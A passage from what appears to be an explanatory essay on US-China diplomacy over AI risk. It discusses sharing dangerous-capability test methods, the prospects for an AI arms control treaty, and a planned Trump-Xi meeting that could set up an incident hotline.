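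The exchange on testing could matter more for restraint. If American and Chinese experts ran the same tests and found the same dangers, their governments might come to agree on how large c is. Abraham and colleagues consider such agreement necessary for cooperation. Sharing test methods would also reveal less than sharing models, although a test for dangerous abilities can show a rival what to aim for.

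The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", although Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. There they could agree on what counts as an incident and name the officials who would answer the hotline, since neither step would require much trust.
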